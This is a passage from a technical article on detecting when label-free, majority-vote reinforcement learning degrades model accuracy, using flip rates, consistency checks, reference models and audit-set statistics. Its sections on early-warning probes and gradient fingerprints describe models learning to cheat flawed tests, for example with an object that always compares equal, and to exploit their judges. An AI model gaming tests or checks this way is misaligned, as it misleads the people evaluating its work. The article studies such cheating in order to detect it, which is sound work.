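flip rate = (steps in the last W at which the majority answer changed) / W

The idea is that a high flip rate means the model hasn't settled on one of several answers, and a sudden fall means it has. The assumption is that the answer it settles on is often wrong when the model finds the question hard. If so, the best time to intervene is before the flip rate falls, since Hwang and colleagues found that once a letter had reached 95% probability, it kept its lead.

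In the paper's curves for three models, the flip rate generally peaks and then falls before accuracy visibly drops. On MATH-500, 41.1% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's samples were correct while the flip rate was high, and 3.3% were correct after it had collapsed. The 3.3% figure probably covers only the problems the model ended up failing, since its overall accuracy on MATH-500 rose during training.

The flip rate also falls when the model settles on the right answer. The paper's training method, TTRL-Guard, tries to distinguish this from settling on a wrong answer by recording whether a question's flip rate has ever exceeded a threshold. But a right answer can win a close contest, and a wrong one can lead from the start. TTRL-Guard can therefore treat a question with a high vote share as suspect whatever its history. It sometimes skips updates on such questions if they were once contested, and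 temporarily reduces their reward if they never were.

A model that isn't changing can also have a high flip rate. Suppose it gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%. The majority answer then changes between two successive votes about 48% of the time with eight samples per vote and about 33% with 64. Flip rates are therefore comparable only when each vote uses the same number of samples. Holding several votes on one frozen checkpoint shows how many flips come from sampling alone.

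Compared with plain majority-vote training, TTRL-Guard raised average accuracy from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The largest relative gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was on AIME 2025, from 15.6% to 24.1%, but on 30 questions that amounts to between two and three more correct answers. These gains are also only indirect evidence that the flip rate works as an alarm, because the method reduces many rewards and skips some updates, so part of its benefit could come from slower training.

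The thresholds also need tuning for each dataset, and according to the paper, the method should work best when the starting model gets about 30% to 70% of single answers right. Without labels, nobody can check either the tuning or the starting accuracy.

### Checks on altered questions

A held-out consistency check measures a logical relation that training doesn't reward. It is informative only if a model that has learned to exploit the optimized score would fail it. For example, checking whether answers stay the same when questions are rephrased won't catch a model that gives the same answer to every question.

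Changing a quantity in the question avoids part of this problem. If a question asks for the mass of sucrose in a solution, one can double the volume and check whether the answer doubles. A model that always answers 0 would still pass, so the check should also require the two answers to differ.

Even then, a model can pass with a wrong formula. If it uses the wrong molar mass for sucrose, its answer still doubles when the volume doubles. If the writer of the altered question got the relation right, a failed check is fairly good evidence of an error, but a passed check is much weaker evidence that the answers are correct.

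### Disagreement with another model

A second model, trained by someone else and kept fixed, can serve as a reference. Evaluators give both models the same questions and track how often their majority answers match. This assumes that the two models tend to make different mistakes, so they disagree more when the model being optimized becomes less accurate.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let a be the trained model's accuracy, b the reference model's accuracy, and r the probability that both give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If being right is independent between the two models, then

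agreement = a·b + r(1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose the trained model falls from 60% to 50%.

| Reference model's accuracy | r | Agreement before | Agreement after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 36.0% | 30.0% | 6.0 points |
| 60% | 0.6 | 45.6% | 42.0% | 3.6 points |
| 40% | 0.6 | 38.4% | 38.0% | 0.4 points |

The signal almost disappears when errors are shared and the reference is weaker. In the last row, a 10-point fall in accuracy would be practically impossible to detect.

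An r of 0.6 is realistic. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed. A reference model from another company is therefore less independent than it may seem, especially if both models are strong.

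Disagreement can also increase because the trained model has improved. If the trained model and the reference model start with the same wrong answer and training corrects the trained model, they begin to disagree. The reference model must also not be used in the reward. He and colleagues list a method that rewards agreement with the combined votes of several models. Agreement with those models is then no longer a held-out measure.

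### Programs as checkers

Running a program can add information that the model's answers don't contain, and for some tasks it removes the need for an answer key. In the Countdown task, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A short program can check any answer exactly, so the impossibility argument doesn't apply.

Most mathematics problems don't have such a check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives extra votes to solutions whose answers match a program's output, on the stated assumption that these solutions are more reliable. One could track the share of matching solutions to detect the breakdown.

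This check can miss faulty reasoning because the program follows the solution's own reasoning. If a solution contains an arithmetic mistake, the program's output will probably differ from its answer. But the program may well reproduce the error if the solution uses the wrong equation and solves it correctly. A model could therefore become less accurate while the share of matching solutions stayed high. The language model may also write a faulty program for a correct solution, causing a false alarm.

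The evidence for this kind of checking comes from using it in the reward. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with program-checked votes instead of plain votes raised its final accuracy from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, from 48.9% to 50.9% on AMC and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The checks therefore probably carried some information about correctness, but these results don't show how well a falling match rate would warn of a breakdown. The model may also learn to satisfy any checks used in the reward, so a monitor would need a different checker.

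With a less reliable checker, even a correctly measured fall in reward accuracy doesn't prove that the model is getting worse. In a Countdown experiment, He and colleagues had models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters judge their own solutions and trained them on those judgments. Around step 200, reward accuracy fell as the models began to exploit the judge, but it later recovered and settled above 0.5. True accuracy kept rising throughout.

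### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1% when a model trains on its own majority votes. It is meant to predict how much the model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with true labels, so that developers can choose a starting model without training every candidate in full.

The collapse step was tested on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families by comparing it with each model's improvement on AIME 2024 after one pass of labelled training on DAPO. Models that collapsed later improved more. The collapse step predicted the improvement at least as well as a common alternative, the gap between a model's success rate with 256 attempts and with one.

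Updating the model after every question made the test faster by causing the collapse to happen sooner. The seven models then collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. These fall into two widely separated groups, so a strong correlation across the seven models may mostly reflect the difference between the groups. It is weaker evidence that the measure can rank two similar models.

The estimated total for all seven models was 1.19 billion tokens, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion for labelled training. This assumes 32 questions per step. With 64, the default in the main experiments, the total would be only 2.8 times smaller.

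Although the training needs no labels, finding the Model Collapse Step as defined does, so the paper's claim that the measure needs no ground truth also doesn't hold. The step is where reward accuracy crosses 1%. The paper's appendix defines reward accuracy by comparison with the true reward, which requires the correct answer.

This doesn't require many labelled questions, however. One could score a single random sample from each of 300 labelled training questions. If none of the samples has the right reward, reward accuracy is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

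Vote counts alone can sometimes show that a model has not yet reached the Model Collapse Step. When the majority answer is wrong, the reward is wrong only for samples that gave that answer or the correct one. Reward accuracy is therefore at least the share of samples outside the two most common answers. In the opening example, with votes of seven, two and one, reward accuracy is at least 10%. If that share averages more than 1% across the training questions, the model hasn't reached the step. If the share averages less, reward accuracy could be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

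One could instead record the step at which the average vote share reaches a threshold such as 0.99. This needs no labels, but it is a different measure, so someone would have to test whether it ranks models the same way. The 32-question runs suggest that it can mark a model as collapsed even when its accuracy is stable.

The Model Collapse Step also comes too late to serve as a warning. Reward accuracy can't be lower than label accuracy, so it drops below 1% only when fewer than 1% of majority answers are right. By then, accuracy will usually have been falling for some time. The step also reflects results on the training questions, which can differ from results on the test. In the run on 32 questions with wrong majorities, label accuracy reached zero and the vote share rose towards 1, so reward accuracy must have been approaching zero, but test accuracy improved.

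### Early-warning probes

Researchers have also developed warnings for models that learn to cheat on tests and verifiers. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems, using a flawed set of tests as the proxy and a complete set as the gold score. The flawed tests allowed three tricks, including returning an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

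At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked three questions about each: whether it solves the task, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how it would get past them. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of solutions on which all three replies scored at least 4.

In the main experiments, with a 14-billion-parameter coding model, the probe score passed 0.35 near step 124. Sustained cheating, defined as cheating in at least 25% of solutions in two consecutive evaluations, began near step 164. The probe therefore gave about 40 steps of warning, although the 0.35 threshold only describes these results, and a new run would need a threshold chosen in advance. The probe score also carried information about later cheating that the current cheating rate did not. Among checkpoints where less than 5% of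 solutions cheated, the rate 20 steps later was 37% if the probe score was high and 5% if it was low.

The probe measures what the model can infer about the tests, which doesn't always match its behavior. When Beigi and colleagues switched a cheating model to the complete tests, cheating fell from 40% to 3% of solutions, but the probe score stayed at about 0.73. The score was a false alarm about current behavior but still useful as a measure of risk, because cheating returned within 22 steps after they restored the flawed tests.

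Nobody appears to have tried this probe on a consistency score, and there are reasons to doubt that it would work there. A programming test is separate from the model and has specific gaps that the model can describe, whereas a majority vote depends on the model's other samples. One could ask a model whether an answer is correct and whether most of its own attempts would give that answer, then look for cases where it says no to the first question and yes to the second. But sharpening can reduce accuracy while the model still believes its wrong answers, in which case it will say yes to both. The probe might therefore detect some exploitation of the score, but not a decline that occurs because most samples agree on a wrong answer the model believes.

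The probe also needs labels. Beigi and colleagues used the complete tests to identify the cheating solutions in their fixed set. The equivalent for a consistency score would be a set of popular wrong answers, and finding them would require an answer key.

### Gradient fingerprints

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) look for differences in how a model processes its own solutions. For each solution, they calculate the change in a small set of added weights that would make the solution more likely, then compress that change into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint. An algorithm divides the fingerprints into two clusters. An inspector, which was a strong language model in the experiments, then examines the 16 solutions nearest the center of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the cheating.

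The tests of the method used mathematics and code problems whose prompts leaked the answer, and multiple-choice logic questions that a model could get right by guessing. On the code and logic questions, the method's F1 score, which combines the share of cheating it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was about 80%. The better of two existing methods scored about 60%. Performance fell once more than 90% of solutions involved cheating, because the algorithm tends to form clusters of similar size.

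This last limitation matters for consistency training because nearly all outputs are of the same kind after a complete collapse, so the method would have to detect the collapse before it is complete. The algorithm also forms two clusters when there is no cheating, so the inspector has to notice that neither is suspicious.

In these detection experiments, Wang and colleagues rewarded correct answers, some of which the model had reached in the wrong way. They didn't test a consistency score. A majority vote can reward wrong answers that the model reached through a serious attempt at the problem, and these may leave much the same fingerprint as correct solutions. A useful first test would be to apply the method to saved checkpoints from a run that ended in constant answers and see whether it detects the problem before accuracy on labelled questions falls.

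### How many labelled questions an audit needs

A small audit set measures accuracy directly, so it avoids most of these assumptions. The number of questions depends on the size of the decline one wants to detect. With separate samples of questions at two checkpoints, the number per checkpoint is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a fall from 60% to 50%, this gives about 385 questions per checkpoint, or 770 in total.

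Reusing the same questions is much cheaper. Suppose the model loses 18% of the questions (right before, wrong now) and gains 8% (wrong before, right now), which is the same net fall of 10 points. With l for the share lost and g for the share gained, the required number is

n = (1.96√(l + g) + 0.84√(l + g − (l − g)²))² / (l − g)²

This gives about 200 questions in total. Detecting a smaller decline requires many more. For a fall from 60% to 55%, it takes about 1,530 questions per checkpoint with separate samples, or about 660 reused questions if the model loses 13% of them and gains 8%.

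Measuring the change in majority-answer accuracy between two checkpoints takes even fewer labels, because only questions whose majority answer changed can affect it. If 60 of 200 majority answers have changed, labelling those 60 questions shows exactly how many correct answers the model gained and lost. The person labelling them shouldn't know which checkpoint gave which answer. Estimating the level of accuracy still requires labels for a random sample of all the questions.

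Using an audit set also means assuming that its questions represent the ones people care about. In subjects at the limit of human expertise, trusted answers may exist only for the easier questions. The MATH-500 results by difficulty level showed that a model trained on its own votes can do far better on easy problems than on hard ones, so it could score well on an audit of easy questions while its accuracy on hard ones was low or falling. The impossibility argument still applies to questions outside the range of the labelled ones.

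### Repeated looks at the audit set

Testing at every checkpoint increases the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm 40% of the time when nothing has changed. Tests that share a baseline and reuse the same questions aren't independent, so the actual figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of planned tests. With ten tests, each uses a level of 0.5%, and the number of reused questions needed to detect the fall from 60% to 50% rises from about 200 to about 345. Planning fewer tests requires a smaller correction, but a decline may then go unnoticed for longer.

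Comparing each checkpoint with the best one so far can make accuracy seem to fall when it hasn't. If accuracy is constant at 60% and is measured ten times with separate samples of 385 questions, the highest result will be about 64% on average, so a typical next measurement will look like a decline. A baseline chosen in advance, such as the starting model or the checkpoint at step 100, avoids this problem.

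The audit set must also not influence training. Training on its questions would violate this, and choosing between runs by their audit scores has a similar but smaller effect, because it turns the score into a proxy to optimize. Suppose someone tries 20 combinations of settings that all give a true accuracy of 60%, measures each with a separate sample of 200 questions, and keeps the one that scores highest. Its measured accuracy will be about 66.5% on average, because the selection favors scores that were raised by noise.

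Deciding when to stop also steers the training, though only mildly if done once, so final accuracy needs to be measured on a separate labelled set. Tuning settings as well requires a third set.

### A monitoring procedure

Before training, one collects the labelled sets from the kind of questions the model will have to answer and removes any that also appear in the training data. A stopping set of about 350 questions is large enough to test ten times for a 10-point fall in accuracy. It is sensible to schedule six or seven tests and keep the rest for when an alarm goes off. Running the vote several times on the frozen starting model gives a baseline for flips and changed answers.

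Vote share, KL divergence, entropy and answer length are already part of the measurement protocol for each checkpoint, but they are worth logging at every step. So are these other measures that need no labels:

- the number of different answers per question and the share of samples outside the two most common answers
- the flip rate, always with the same number of samples
- the amount of repetition
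- the most common final answers across all questions

At each checkpoint, one also runs the altered-question checks, measures agreement with the fixed reference model, and counts how many majority answers on the stopping set differ from the baseline checkpoint's.

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| Few majority answers have changed | Postpone the labelled test, since accuracy on majority answers can't have moved by more than that share |
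| The vote share nears 1, flips nearly stop, or length changes sharply | Save a checkpoint and use one of the reserve tests |
| Altered-question checks fail more often, or disagreement with the reference model increases | Read a sample of the outputs and use a reserve test |
| Unrelated questions get the same answer, or the text becomes unreadable | Pause at once and test the earlier checkpoints |
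| Accuracy on the stopping set falls significantly | Stop and return to the last checkpoint before the decline |
| An alarm goes off but accuracy on the stopping set holds | Continue, and record the false alarm so that later runs can use a better threshold |

More labels are worth buying when an alarm persists but the stopping set is too small to show whether accuracy has fallen by an amount that matters, such as 5 points. They are also worth buying when the training questions become harder or move to a new subject, so that the old set no longer represents them, or when people have used the stopping set for so many decisions that its results are no longer trustworthy. If labels are expensive and the aim is to measure a change in accuracy, the questions whose majority answers have changed should be labeled first.

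If no labels are available, the safest rule is to fix the number of training steps in advance, based on a labelled run with a similar model and similar questions, and to stop earlier if the outputs become constant or unreadable. This assumes that the new run will break down no sooner than the labelled one, which may not hold, since some models in the published runs collapsed within 40 steps and others lasted for hundreds.
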